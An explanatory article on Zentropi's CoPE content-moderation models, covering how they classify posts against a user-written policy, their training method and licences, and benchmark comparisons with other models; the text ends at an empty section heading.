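# CoPE: Zentropi's open model for labelling content against a written policy

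## What is CoPE, and on what terms was it released?

CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is a family of small language models for content moderation, which means deciding which posts and messages an online platform removes, restricts or leaves alone. A user gives the model a post or message and a content policy, which is a written set of rules for what does and does not count under a label. The model then classifies the content as meeting the policy's criteria or not. Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner founded Zentropi, the public benefit company that makes CoPE. Willner earlier headed trust and safety at OpenAI, community policy at Airbnb and content policy at Facebook, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *David Willner* profile.

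The more usual tool for this job is a fixed-taxonomy classifier, a model trained to detect a set list of harm categories. The labelled training examples define each category, so a platform can't change a rule by editing a document. If it wants its hate speech rule to cover immigrants as well as religious groups, someone has to gather examples, label them under the new rule, and retrain and retest the model. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) puts several well-known classifiers in this group, including Google's ShieldGemma and Ai2's WildGuard.

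A classifier's built-in definition may not match a platform's rules, even if those rules never change. One forum might forbid microaggressions against a long list of groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. The same post can break the first forum's rules and comply with the second's, so a classifier with one definition will mislabel it for one of them.

When a model reads the policy at run time, an approach usually called "bring your own policy", users can change a rule by editing the text. Any general-purpose language model can attempt this with the rules pasted into its prompt, but Chakrabarti and colleagues object that large models are too expensive and too slow to check every post. They also cite work by Konstantinos Palla and colleagues on how small changes in prompt wording shift the answers. Chakrabarti and colleagues list other specialised models that take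 the policy in the prompt, namely OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and STAND-Guard. Zentropi wanted a model that was cheap enough to run on everything and policy-steerable, which means that its labels change correctly when the written policy changes. Its training method, contradictory example training, shows the model the same content with different correct labels under different policies, so that it has to read the policy.

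### One request, step by step

A request to the first model, CoPE-A-9B, is a single block of text. It opens with a fixed instruction to check the content against the policy and answer "1" if any of the policy's labels applies and "0" if none does. Zentropi gives the template in the model card, *CoPE-A*, its documentation page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The policy comes next. It contains, in a set order, a short overview of the subject, definitions of terms, guidance on ambiguous language, and the label, with lists of what it includes and excludes. The content follows the policy, and the prompt ends with a heading for the answer.

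In a hypothetical example, a second-hand marketplace bans the sale of live animals but makes an exception for adoption fees of up to $50. Somebody posts: "Two kittens to a good home, $30 to cover their jabs." The correct answer is 0. If the marketplace deletes the exception and submits the same post again, the correct answer is 1, with no retraining of the model.

The model outputs a single token, 0 or 1. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.) To produce it, the model first computes a probability for every token it could emit, and the probabilities of "0" and "1" give more information than the answer alone. A user who runs the model can turn them into a score by dividing the probability of "1" by the sum of the two. If "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "0" has 0.18, the score is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8.

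Zentropi's hosted service returns a score of this kind. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a documentation page for the moderation software Coop, defines 0 as confidently safe, 0.5 as uncertain and 1 as confidently violating. A moderation team can write a rule that acts only on scores above 0.8, for example, and send content with mid-range scores to a person.

Such a score ranks content by the model's confidence, but a score of 0.8 can't be assumed to mean an 80% chance of a violation unless it has been checked against labelled data. *CoPE-B-A4B*, Zentropi's card for its next text model, warns that thresholds that worked for CoPE-A will not carry over, because the new model puts more of its probability on the answer it chooses.

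Choosing a threshold means trading one kind of error for another, and three standard measures describe this trade-off. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Recall (R) is the share of true cases that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

Suppose that 100 posts in a batch of 1,000 break a rule, and that the model flags 120 posts, 90 of them rightly. Precision is 90/120, or 75%. Recall is 90/100, or 90%. F1 comes to about 82%. Now raise the threshold, so that the model flags only 80 posts, 76 of them rightly: precision rises to 95%, recall falls to 76%, and F1 is about 84%. The two F1 scores are close, but the first setting wrongly flags 30 posts and misses 10, while the second wrongly flags 4 and misses 24. A platform for children and a political forum might reasonably choose differently. (Plain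 accuracy would be less use here, because a model that flagged nothing at all would be right about 900 of the 1,000.)

For a policy-steerable model, "true case" means true under the policy the user supplied. An F1 score therefore depends on both the model and the set of policies used to test it.

### What CoPE-A-9B can and cannot take in

Zentropi built CoPE-A-9B on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with about nine billion parameters, which anyone may download and run, subject to a licence. Zentropi supplies a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour without retraining all of it. The user downloads the base model and the adapter, then merges them.

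The limits follow partly from the base model and partly from choices in training:

- Policy and content together must fit in 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, so a long policy leaves less room for the content.
- The model handles text only, and Zentropi trained and tested it only on US English. Gemma 2 copes with other languages, but Chakrabarti and colleagues did not check whether CoPE does.
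- The answer is yes or no. If a policy defines several labels, a 1 means that at least one of them applies, with no sign of which.
- The model cannot look anything up. It cannot tell whether a claim is true or a link malicious unless the prompt itself contains what it needs.
- It gives no explanation. A moderator who handles an appeal learns that the post met the policy, and has to work out which criterion it met.

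The model also answers only after it has read everything, which is late if the content is a chatbot's reply that the user is already reading. Zentropi's *CoPE Streaming Probe* (2026) describes an add-on for this case. At each token, a simple logistic regression uses the 3,584 numbers that make up CoPE-A's internal state to estimate the probability of a violation. The estimate can jump from 0.95 on one token to 0.01 on the next, so Zentropi recommends a moving average. It also recommends treating the result as an early warning, because a sentence that looks like a threat may turn out to be a quotation.

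### Versions and dates

Sources give different dates for the first CoPE release, mostly because they date different events. The CoPE-A card, dated 19 December 2024, already describes the model in full and includes instructions for developers on merging the adapter, but it also offers a limited number of pilot partners "early access to the model weights". Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), posted on 22 October, puts the original release "almost two years ago" and links to Willner's LinkedIn article introducing CoPE. That fits an announcement in the last weeks of 2024, when Zentropi was only weeks old, since the company celebrated its second birthday in the first week of November 2026.

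ROOST, an organisation that promotes open online-safety tools, gives 20 July 2025 as the release date of CoPE-A-9B. The paper on the method followed in December 2025, although the model card had linked to a research talk on the training a year earlier. Most likely, Zentropi announced the model around December 2024 and gave the weights to selected partners, made them generally available in July 2025, and published the full method that December. The July date is the least certain, since it rests on ROOST alone and might refer to a particular version of the weights.

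The later dates are clearer. Zentropi released CoPE-B-A4B on 27 May 2026, and ROOST welcomed it into its community of models the same day.

| Version | Date | Base model and size | Input | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A-9B | Announced about Dec 2024; weights July 2025, per ROOST | Gemma 2 9B with LoRA adapter; about 9B parameters | Text; 8K tokens | OpenRAIL, plus Google's Gemma terms |
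| CoPE-B-A4B | 27 May 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B; 25.2B parameters, 3.8B active | Text; 256K tokens | Apache 2.0 |
| CoPE-B-A4B-MM | Card of 27 May 2026 | Same as CoPE-B-A4B | Text, images, video; 256K tokens | Commercial, subscribers only |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 22 October 2026 | See model card | Text; up to 26 policies per call | Open weights; terms on model card |

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 128 small sub-networks, and each token passes through only eight of them. The model has to hold all 25.2 billion parameters in memory but uses only 3.8 billion, the "active" parameters, for each token.

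CoPE-B-A4B returns a single 0 or 1, as its predecessor did, while CoPE-B-S1 is a decision model, which returns probabilities over predefined answers instead of writing text. The user sends the content once with a list of questions, each containing a policy, and receives a probability for each question. The sample response in Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) shows 0.97 for one policy. The software takes every answer from the computation that processes the prompt, so the model generates no output tokens.

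When a model judges content against many policies at once, its verdict on one can sway its verdict on another. Zentropi trained CoPE to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions individually before a platform takes a sensitive action.

### Licences, and the worry about censorship

Chakrabarti and colleagues released CoPE-A under an OpenRAIL licence, which lets people use, modify and share the model but forbids certain uses and requires them to impose the same prohibitions on anyone they share it with. The model card lists surveillance among the prohibited uses. Users must agree to share their contact details before they can see the files on Hugging Face. Because CoPE-A is an adapter that only works with Gemma 2, they must also accept Google's terms for that model, which include a separate prohibited-use policy.

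This makes CoPE-A an "open weights" model rather than an "open source" one, although Willner calls it open source in Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. By the standard definition, an open-source licence may not exclude fields of use, and OpenRAIL is designed to exclude some.

CoPE-B-A4B has a better claim to being open, because its weights are released under Apache 2.0, a recognised open-source licence. Its training data does not appear to be public, since Zentropi's Hugging Face page, *Content Classifiers That Follows Your Policy*, listed no public datasets in mid-2026. The multimodal version is proprietary, and even self-hosting it requires a subscription, according to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* card. CoPE-B-S1 is described as "open weight", which means that people can download the parameters but doesn't specify how they may use them,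 so anyone planning to deploy it should first read the licence on its card.

CoPE-A was restricted out of fear that censors would use it, since a model that enforces any policy will enforce theirs. A ministry that wanted to suppress talk of a strike would once have needed thousands of labelled posts to train a filter, but with a model that follows a written policy, it might need only a page of text. The training does nothing to discourage this, because Chakrabarti and colleagues consider it immaterial whether a training policy is wise, as long as it is clearly worded. They cite Freedom House's count of at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech, and they concede that CoPE could make such systems more effective.

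They propose that models of this kind carry a licence that explicitly prohibits mass surveillance and protects privacy, using definitions from a UN Special Rapporteur's guidance. The terms would also bind downstream users, who would be responsible for what the model does when they use it. The licensor could restrict or update the model after a violation.

The restrictions are hard to enforce, an objection the paper also raises, citing Kate Downing's 2023 essay *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. Zentropi cannot see what happens on other people's servers or recall files they have already copied. Chakrabarti and colleagues still think that explicit restrictions create some accountability "in places where rule of law is respected". That seems right for a surveillance vendor in a country with working courts, which might well hesitate to break the licence. But the fear was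 mainly about authoritarian governments, and a software licence does very little to restrain them.

Five months after the paper, Zentropi dropped the restrictions from its next text model, CoPE-B-A4B. Surveillance moved from "prohibited uses" on the CoPE-A card to "discouraged uses" on the new one, and the new model's Apache 2.0 licence permits it. Zentropi says it chose that licence to give all AI-powered platforms access to the tool, and it invites researchers to work with it on technical ways to reduce the dual-use risk. The company may have concluded that the old terms mostly burdened people who would have behaved well anyway, but it does not say so on the card.

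## How was CoPE trained to follow the policy it is given?

A model can learn to label hate speech well without using the policy in its prompt. If every training example pairs a post with the same rules, the rules don't help the model choose between labels, so it can ignore them and learn what hateful posts usually look like. Its accuracy will then drop when someone edits the rules.

In principle, contradictory example training removes this shortcut. Chakrabarti and colleagues built their training data from triplets of a policy, a piece of content and a label. Each label is correct for its policy, but the same content also appears under other policies with the opposite label.

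Suppose that five hate speech policies run from very permissive to very strict, and that one of the posts is "Typical boomer, can't even open a PDF." The two most permissive policies cover only threats and dehumanising language, so the correct label is 0. The other three also cover insulting stereotypes about age, so the correct label is 1. A model that ignores the policy has the same input each time, so it has to give the same answer in all five cases. However much it learns about the post, the best it can do is answer 1, which is right in three of the five cases, or 60%.

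The same limit applies to the usual training loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A policy-blind model does best by giving "1" a probability of 0.6 every time, for an average loss of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. A model that uses the policy can get close to zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the weights towards answers that depend on the policy's text.

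Only posts on which the policies disagree create this pressure. All five policies would flag a death threat against an ethnic group, and none would flag a soup recipe. If the policies split three to two on 30 of every 100 posts and agree on the other 70, a model that ignores the policy can still get 88% right, which could be mistaken for decent performance. Chakrabarti and colleagues chose subject areas with content across a wide range of intensity, which makes disputed posts easier to find, but they don't report what share of their posts was disputed.

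The policies also have to be clear. Under a rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", a model can rely on a general sense of what people find offensive. It is less able to do this under a rule that defines violence and lists the groups, especially if the definition or the list is unusual, because general knowledge then gives the wrong answer.

### Binocular labelling

The method needs dozens of clear policies, each with its own set of labels, and labelling everything by hand would take a very long time. Chakrabarti and colleagues used binocular labelling, which means labelling content under two wordings of one policy and using the disagreements to find unclear text and doubtful labels. It works like this:

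1. The team writes a policy by hand.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites it in wording as different as possible, with the same meaning, format and length. The team simplifies convoluted sentences and replaces odd word choices.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs GPT-4 through several rounds of reasoning, labels a collection of posts under the reworded policy. It then labels the same posts under the original.
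4. The team sets aside every post whose two labels match and reads only the mismatches. For each one, it keeps the label that better fits the hand-written policy.
5. The team revises the hand-written policy, drawing on the mismatches and on the explanation that SafetyKit gives for each label.
6. The process repeats from step 2 until the two sets of labels agree at an F1 above 0.9.

If a policy bans "attacks" on a religious group and the rewording bans "assaults", SafetyKit might flag an insult under the first wording but not the second. The team learns from the mismatch that "attack" needs a definition, and can state in the next draft whether insults count.

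The F1 in the last step compares the two sets of labels and is the same whichever set is the reference. If SafetyKit flags 180 of 1,000 posts under both wordings, 15 under the original only and 20 under the rewording only, F1 is (2 × 180)/(195 + 200), or 0.91, so the policy passes. The team then reads the 35 posts whose labels differ instead of all 1,000. After the last round, human labellers review the remaining discrepancies and settle the labels for training.

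### From seven seed policies to 60,000 labels

The team wrote a seed policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation, to keep it separate from harassment. The seed policies were moderately strict, because such policies tend to have long lists of both what they cover and what they exempt, which gives an editor plenty to add or remove.

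The team made four more versions of each seed by widening or narrowing these lists, giving five per area. Each new version also went through binocular labelling, but in the final round the team kept the reworded text as the policy and took the provisional labels from the other wording. The five versions therefore differ in phrasing as well as in strictness.

In some areas the team also made three to five variants of each version, or about 15 to 25 per seed policy. They made small cuts, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups, and left the remaining wording unchanged. SafetyKit relabelled the same posts under each variant, and the team reviewed the labels that changed.

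The small cuts probably matter a great deal, because a model could use another shortcut on the five strictness versions. It could estimate how nasty a post is and how strict the policy sounds, then answer 1 if the post is nasty enough for a policy of that kind. It would get the boomer comment right all five times without checking any particular criterion. But deleting one religion from the list leaves the policy sounding about as strict as before, while the correct labels for insults against that religion change from 1 to 0. The model has to use the list to get those right. Chakrabarti and colleagues made such variants for only "a subset of the subject matter areas" and don't say which, so CoPE may still use the strictness shortcut in the others.

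Zentropi claims that a model trained on very permissive and very strict policies learns to apply any policy in between. That is plausible for policies that differ only in strictness. But a forum's policy might be strict about religion and lenient about age, and only the small policy variants train the model for such mixed cases.

The resulting dataset was small. On the CoPE-A card, Zentropi reports about 60,000 labels, each for a different pairing of a policy with content from public internet forums. If the team labelled each post under at least the five main versions in its area, the dataset has at most about 12,000 different posts across all seven areas.

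### What the agreement score measures

Binocular labelling makes sensible use of limited time by directing people to the posts where wording makes a difference. But people never review a mistake that SafetyKit makes under both wordings. If a policy exempts people who quote a slur to report it, and SafetyKit misses the exemption both times, the two labels match, so the team doesn't review the post and the wrong label goes into the training data. This could happen quite often, since the same GPT-4 system reads both wordings and one is a paraphrase of the other. It seems most likely with very permissive policies, because GPT-4's own training about what is harmful may lead it to flag a vicious comment that the policy allows.

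Chakrabarti and colleagues also define a clear policy as one that independent people apply with the same results, at an F1 of at least 0.9, but their procedure compares two machine labellings. They report no human agreement figure for any of their policies. Their comparison is closer to asking one annotator the same question twice in different words. A high score shows that the annotator is consistent, but another annotator might consistently disagree.

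A labeller that ignored both wordings and went by its own idea of hate speech would score a perfect 1.0. CoPE's training method is meant to prevent this kind of behaviour in the model, so it would be a problem if the labels reflected it. The five strictness versions provide a partial check. If SafetyKit had ignored the policies altogether, it would have produced the same labels for all five, but Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the labels as systematically different. The check is weaker for the small variants. If SafetyKit overlooked the removal of a protected group, the old label stayed in place, and a review of changed labels would not have caught the error.

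The labels may still have been good. GPT-4 reads policies fairly well, and the team wrote the policies and corrected many of the hard cases by hand. But the 0.9 threshold can't confirm that the labels were good. CoPE-A scored worst on harassment, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether this came from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject. A sample of matching labels, checked by people who hadn't seen SafetyKit's answers, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

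Chakrabarti and colleagues also kept the training policies free of criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because the text alone often can't settle either. Real platforms have many such rules, against fraud, impersonation, misinformation or posts meant to humiliate someone. CoPE will still return a 0 or a 1 if a user gives it one of these rules, but it wasn't deliberately trained on rules of this kind. It is probably safer to replace "posts intended to humiliate" with a list of things visible in the text, such as mocking someone's body or sharing an embarrassing private detail.

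Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that very subjective categories may not reach the 0.9 standard. They suggest this could be useful because it makes policy writers spell out what they mean.

### The missing ablation

Zentropi refers readers of the CoPE-B-A4B model card to the December 2025 paper for the full training recipe, including "hyperparameters" and "ablation studies", but the paper contains neither. It names the base model and the LoRA method, but gives no adapter size, learning rate, number of passes over the data or other training settings, and it has no appendix. Another team could copy Zentropi's method for making its data, but would have to find its own training settings.

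The missing ablations are the bigger problem. An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures how much worse the result gets. For CoPE, the obvious ablation would be to train a second model from the same base, with the same number of labels but only one policy per harm area, then test both models on policies neither had seen. The difference between their results would show how much the contradictory examples helped.

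Without that experiment, there are several other explanations for CoPE's performance. Fine-tuning on 60,000 labels of any kind teaches a model the prompt format and the layout of the policies. It also passes on some of GPT-4's skill, through labels that came largely from a GPT-4 tool. The comparisons in the paper don't separate these effects, and they don't include Gemma 2 9B as it was before fine-tuning. (They do include Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from a different family.)

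The CoPE-B-A4B card comes closer, because Zentropi also tested the Gemma 4 model before fine-tuning. Average F1 on Zentropi's own test set rose from 0.76 to 0.81. That gain comes from fine-tuning as a whole, so it is not clear how much of it is due to the contradictory examples.

Chakrabarti and colleagues write that their results "validate the central premise" of contradictory example training. The results show that a model trained this way can perform well. The 60% argument gives a good reason to expect the contradictions to help, but how much they help in practice is still unknown.

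### Later training data

For CoPE-B-A4B, Zentropi kept contradictory example training, with permissive, moderate and stringent policies in each area, but switched to making the labels with a "4-pass LLM-assisted relabeling pipeline". The model card doesn't name the language model, describe the four passes or mention what people check, so it is hard to know whether shared errors are now less likely. Passes by different models would be more likely to expose a misreading than four passes by one model, which could repeat it each time.

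Zentropi applied a stricter version of the idea to the streaming probe, an add-on that estimates the probability of a violation while text is still arriving. Zentropi says that every piece of content in the probe's 9,845 training samples appears with both labels, under different policies, and that every policy has examples of both labels. Without the second condition, a model could learn that a certain policy nearly always goes with a label of 1. Zentropi also marked where each violation begins and labelled only the tokens from that point on as positive. Otherwise the probe would have learned to predict a violation from the first word.

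### Many policies in one pass

CoPE-B-S1, the decision model from October 2026, takes up to 26 policies in one prompt. Its answers can influence one another because the computation for each token draws on all the tokens before it. When the model gets to a policy on threats, its internal state may already reflect a policy on hate speech and how well the post fits it. A post full of slurs but with no threat in it could then score too high for threats. The model could also apply one policy's definition to another, for example if one policy counts anyone under 18 as a minor and the next sets the limit at 16.

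Asking about each policy in a separate call avoids the problem, but 20 policies take 20 calls. Zentropi says it spent more than a year working out how to train the model to keep its answers independent. The company also widened the range of safety subjects in the training data.

Zentropi advises rerunning low-confidence decisions one at a time, which suggests that neighbouring policies still influence an answer somewhat. This won't catch every case, because a neighbouring policy could also push an answer to a confident 0.95. Users who depend on the scores could ask the questions separately, together and in shuffled order on a sample of posts, and measure how much the answers change.

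A second change deals with the length of the policies. Zentropi points out that most decision models are designed for long content and short questions, whereas in safety work the policies are long and stay the same for millions of posts. Checking a 100-token post against ten 1,000-token policies means processing 11,000 tokens in ten separate calls, or 10,100 in one combined call, which is only about 8% fewer.

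The large saving comes from processing the policies once and storing the result. This works if the policies come first in the prompt, because the model's internal state at each token depends only on that token and those before it. The policies therefore produce the same states whatever post follows. The model then processes only about 100 new tokens for each post, although it still has to relate them to the stored ones. If someone edits a policy, the server has to recompute everything from the edit onwards.

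### Tools that rewrite the policy

A model that follows the written policy closely will also follow its mistakes. Willner writes in Tech Policy Press that the new bottleneck in content labelling is drafting clear instructions that reflect the writer's intentions. Zentropi released three tools for this in September 2026, which it describes in *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026). The tools start from a policy and a set of posts that the user has already labelled.

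Policy-only correction changes the policy text and keeps the labels fixed. It generates many revisions, with new phrasings, extra clauses or narrower exceptions. It then runs CoPE with each revision on the labelled posts and keeps those that improve accuracy. Label-only correction treats the policy as the reference and proposes new labels for posts whose current labels don't fit it. Auto-optimisation alternates between the two until the score stops improving.

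Zentropi says it changes both the policy and the labels because an edit to the policy can make some of the old labels wrong, and hardly anyone has time to redo them after every revision. That is a fair point, and old labels often contain hurried reviewers' mistakes.

On a set of Zentropi's own mature policies, policy-only correction raised F1 by 8.4% on average, and auto-optimisation raised it by 11.2%. The 11.2% gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zentropi measured it against labels that the tool had corrected. Changing labels to fit the policy raises the score whether or not the policy is any good. For example, a platform's reviewers might always have flagged veiled threats, such as "I know which bus your daughter takes", while its written policy mentions only explicit ones. Label-only correction could change those labels from 1 to 0, making them agree perfectly with the policy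 even though the platform would no longer catch veiled threats.

The 8.4% doesn't have that problem, because the labels stayed fixed, but it may have a milder one. An optimiser that tries many revisions and keeps the best will pick some that happen to suit the sampled posts, and Zentropi doesn't say whether it measured the gain on posts the optimiser hadn't used. A platform can guard against both problems by keeping some carefully labelled posts away from the optimiser and scoring the finished policy on those.

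## How accurate is CoPE, and what do the tests show?

Nearly every published accuracy figure for CoPE comes from Zentropi's own tests, on posts that Zentropi labelled. In the first test, CoPE-A matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in every area with published results. In a retest in May 2026, CoPE-B-A4B scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.4, but only because of one unusual policy. GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher than the best CoPE model in results Zentropi has since published on how well models follow changes in policy.

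### The first evaluation

Chakrabarti and colleagues kept a random sample of posts and another of policy versions out of training. They then used each model to label the posts under these policies and compared the results with their own labels. LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma are fixed-taxonomy classifiers, so the team tested them only on policies that matched one of their existing categories. Llama 3.1 8B is a general-purpose model about the same size as CoPE-A.

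| Test set (F1, %) | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaGuard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |
| Ethos (public hate speech set) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Zentropi first published these figures on the CoPE-A model card in December 2024, and the paper repeated them a year later.

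The gap is widest for harassment because GPT-4o's recall is low. Every post GPT-4o flagged was harassment by Zentropi's labels, but it flagged only 17% of the true cases. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 1.00 × 0.17/(1.00 + 0.17), or about 29%. The published figure is 30%, presumably because it uses the unrounded recall. A simple average of precision and recall would have been 58.5%.

GPT-4o clearly flagged too few posts under this policy, but it may still have been able to tell harassment from other posts. A lower threshold or a different prompt might have raised its recall a lot. It is also odd that GPT-4o missed 83% of the cases, since the labels came largely from SafetyKit, which runs on the closely related GPT-4. The difference might be due to SafetyKit's several rounds of reasoning or to the GPT-4o prompt, which Chakrabarti and colleagues don't give. CoPE-A leads GPT-4o by about 14 points on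 average across the five internal sets, but by only 6.5 when harassment is excluded.

Ethos is the only test set in the table that Zentropi didn't label, and CoPE-A's lead is much smaller there. CoPE-A beat LlamaGuard 3 by 17 points and ShieldGemma by 11 on Zentropi's own hate speech posts, but by only one point and two points on Ethos. Chakrabarti and colleagues take the Ethos score as a sign that CoPE-A generalises well to unfamiliar policies. However, LlamaGuard 3 scored 83% using its own taxonomy, so a model can evidently do well on Ethos without reading a policy closely. The result still shows that CoPE-A performs well on labels that Zentropi didn't produce.

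The held-out policies were also similar to the training policies. They were versions of the same seven seed policies that Zentropi used for training, so a test policy could be a training policy with one protected group removed. None of the tests covered a new subject, such as a marketplace's ban on selling live animals. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they report scores for each policy as well as for each area, but the paper has only the area scores. The policy scores would have shown whether CoPE-A did equally well under the most permissive and the strictest rules.

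The paper describes tests in seven areas but gives results for only five, with no results or appendix for violent threats or drug sales. CoPE-A's scores in those two areas appeared only in the 2026 retest. It scored 0.76 for violence, the best of 18 models, and 0.68 for drugs, which placed it 13th.

### The 2026 retest

For the launch of CoPE-B-A4B, Zentropi tested 18 models in all seven areas on a relabelled test set. The table shows seven of those models. The last column averages the six areas other than toxicity.

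| Model | Average F1, seven areas | Toxicity F1 | Average F1 without toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B-MM | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.830 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.807 |
| CoPE-A-9B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.813 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, before fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.777 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.777 |

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. CoPE-A's F1 for hate speech fell from 0.91 in the first evaluation to 0.81 here, but ShieldGemma's fell almost as much, from 0.80 to 0.71. For both models, recall held steady and precision fell, which suggests that a smaller share of the new posts counted as hate speech. The drop is probably due to the test, not CoPE-A. CoPE-A's score for sexual content rose from 0.89 to 0.95.

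CoPE-B-A4B averages 0.81 across the seven content areas, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4. That lead depends on toxicity, where CoPE-B-A4B scores 0.80 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.58. Without toxicity, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead, at 0.813 to 0.807. CoPE-B-A4B also leads in violence, but it is level with GPT-5.4 in drugs and self-harm and behind in harassment, hate speech and sexual content.

CoPE-B-A4B scores higher than GPT-5.4 only when toxicity is included. Without it, GPT-5.4 is ahead by so little that the two are about level. Removing any other single area would leave CoPE-B-A4B ahead. The multimodal CoPE-B keeps its lead with or without toxicity.

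Fine-tuning raised Gemma 4's F1 from 0.65 to 0.80 in toxicity and from 0.63 to 0.75 in violence, but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.76 in drugs and from 0.87 to 0.81 in sexual content. In sexual content, CoPE-B-A4B is also well behind CoPE-A, and nearly a third of the posts it flags are false alarms. Zentropi acknowledges the regression and advises users to fit their policy to a set of labelled examples. The multimodal version has the same base model and scored 0.92, so the problem is probably specific to the text-only model.

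### Why toxicity makes such a difference

Zentropi explained its toxicity policy in a November 2025 post, *Observations on Toxicity*, reproduced on webfan.website's *Blog.zentropi.ai* page. The industry usually defines toxicity as roughly "content likely to make people leave a discussion". Zentropi objects that moderators applying this definition must predict how strangers will react. One moderator might think that "This is a terrible approach that completely misses the point" will drive the recipient away, while another sees normal professional criticism, and they can't use the definition to settle the disagreement.

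Zentropi's toxicity policy covers hostility towards people taking part in the conversation, such as belittling, condescension and personal attacks. Hostility towards public figures or other outsiders doesn't count, and neither does harsh criticism of someone's work. Zentropi said its labeller would score differently on existing toxicity datasets because of this definition.

Zentropi doesn't say how many posts the tests used, which would help in comparing the models, but the recall figures give a good idea. With n true cases, recall must be a whole number divided by n. All 18 toxicity figures fit n = 33. For example, 28/33 is 0.85 and 17/33 is 0.52. The drug figures fit 30 true cases and the violence figures fit 39.

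If there were 33 toxic posts, GPT-5.4 flagged all of them and about 47 posts that the policy doesn't cover. CoPE-B-A4B flagged 28 of the 33 and about 9 posts that the policy doesn't cover. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences between the CoPE models' averages (0.82, 0.81 and 0.80) could easily be, because with only 33 toxic posts, one post changes recall by three percentage points. A recall of 28 out of 33 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 93%.

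The false alarms seem to come from GPT-5.4 applying the ordinary idea of toxicity. It may, for example, have flagged insults aimed at a politician who isn't in the thread. GPT-4o also had its lowest precision in this area, at 64%. If so, toxicity is the most informative of the seven areas, because it is the one where the ordinary meaning of the label gives the wrong answer.

But CoPE had an advantage here, because Zentropi trained it on toxicity policies that used the same narrow definition. It may have learned to ignore insults to outsiders whatever the policy says. One could test this by giving CoPE a toxicity policy that covers public figures. If CoPE were following the written policy, it would start flagging those insults.

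### The policy steerability benchmark

Zentropi built a benchmark for this kind of question. It measures whether a model follows different policy stances on the same content, where an ordinary accuracy test also rewards a model for posts that any reasonable policy would treat alike. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists six scores, and Zentropi gave the one for CoPE-B-A4B when it launched CoPE-B-S1 in October. (Jev is a commercial decision model, available only through an API, and gpt-oss-120b is a general-purpose open-weight model from OpenAI.)

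| Model | Steerability | Average F1, May 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | 0.75 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 | 0.81 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.045 | 0.52 |

The two announcements don't explain how Zentropi calculates the steerability score, so 0.766 shouldn't be read as "right 77% of the time". Llama Guard 4, a fixed-taxonomy classifier, averages 0.52 on F1 but scores almost zero on steerability, so the benchmark must remove most of the credit for answers that ignore the policy. It could do this by pairing each post with two policies that require opposite labels, and counting the post only when both answers are right. A model that ignored the policy would then score zero, even though it got half the labels right.

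This makes it a better test of Zentropi's central claim that CoPE follows the policy the user supplies. Models with the same average F1 can differ greatly in that ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b both have an average F1 of 0.75, but gpt-oss-120b scores far higher on steerability.

CoPE-B-A4B beat GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b on average F1 but scored well below both on steerability, the ability that contradictory example training is supposed to develop. Part of its F1 lead therefore probably comes from familiarity with Zentropi's subjects and labels. Zentropi calls steerability the model's main improvement over CoPE-A, but the model card has no steerability score for either model.

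CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.132 higher than its predecessor, after Zentropi added more safety subjects to the training data, and only 0.011 lower than GPT-5.4. That is impressive for an open-weight model, if the result holds outside Zentropi's benchmark. Zentropi also calls it the most steerable model of its size, but this is hard to judge from the published table. The only other small open model there is Llama Guard 4, which isn't designed to follow a user's policy closely. The table leaves out closer rivals, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

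### How far to trust the numbers

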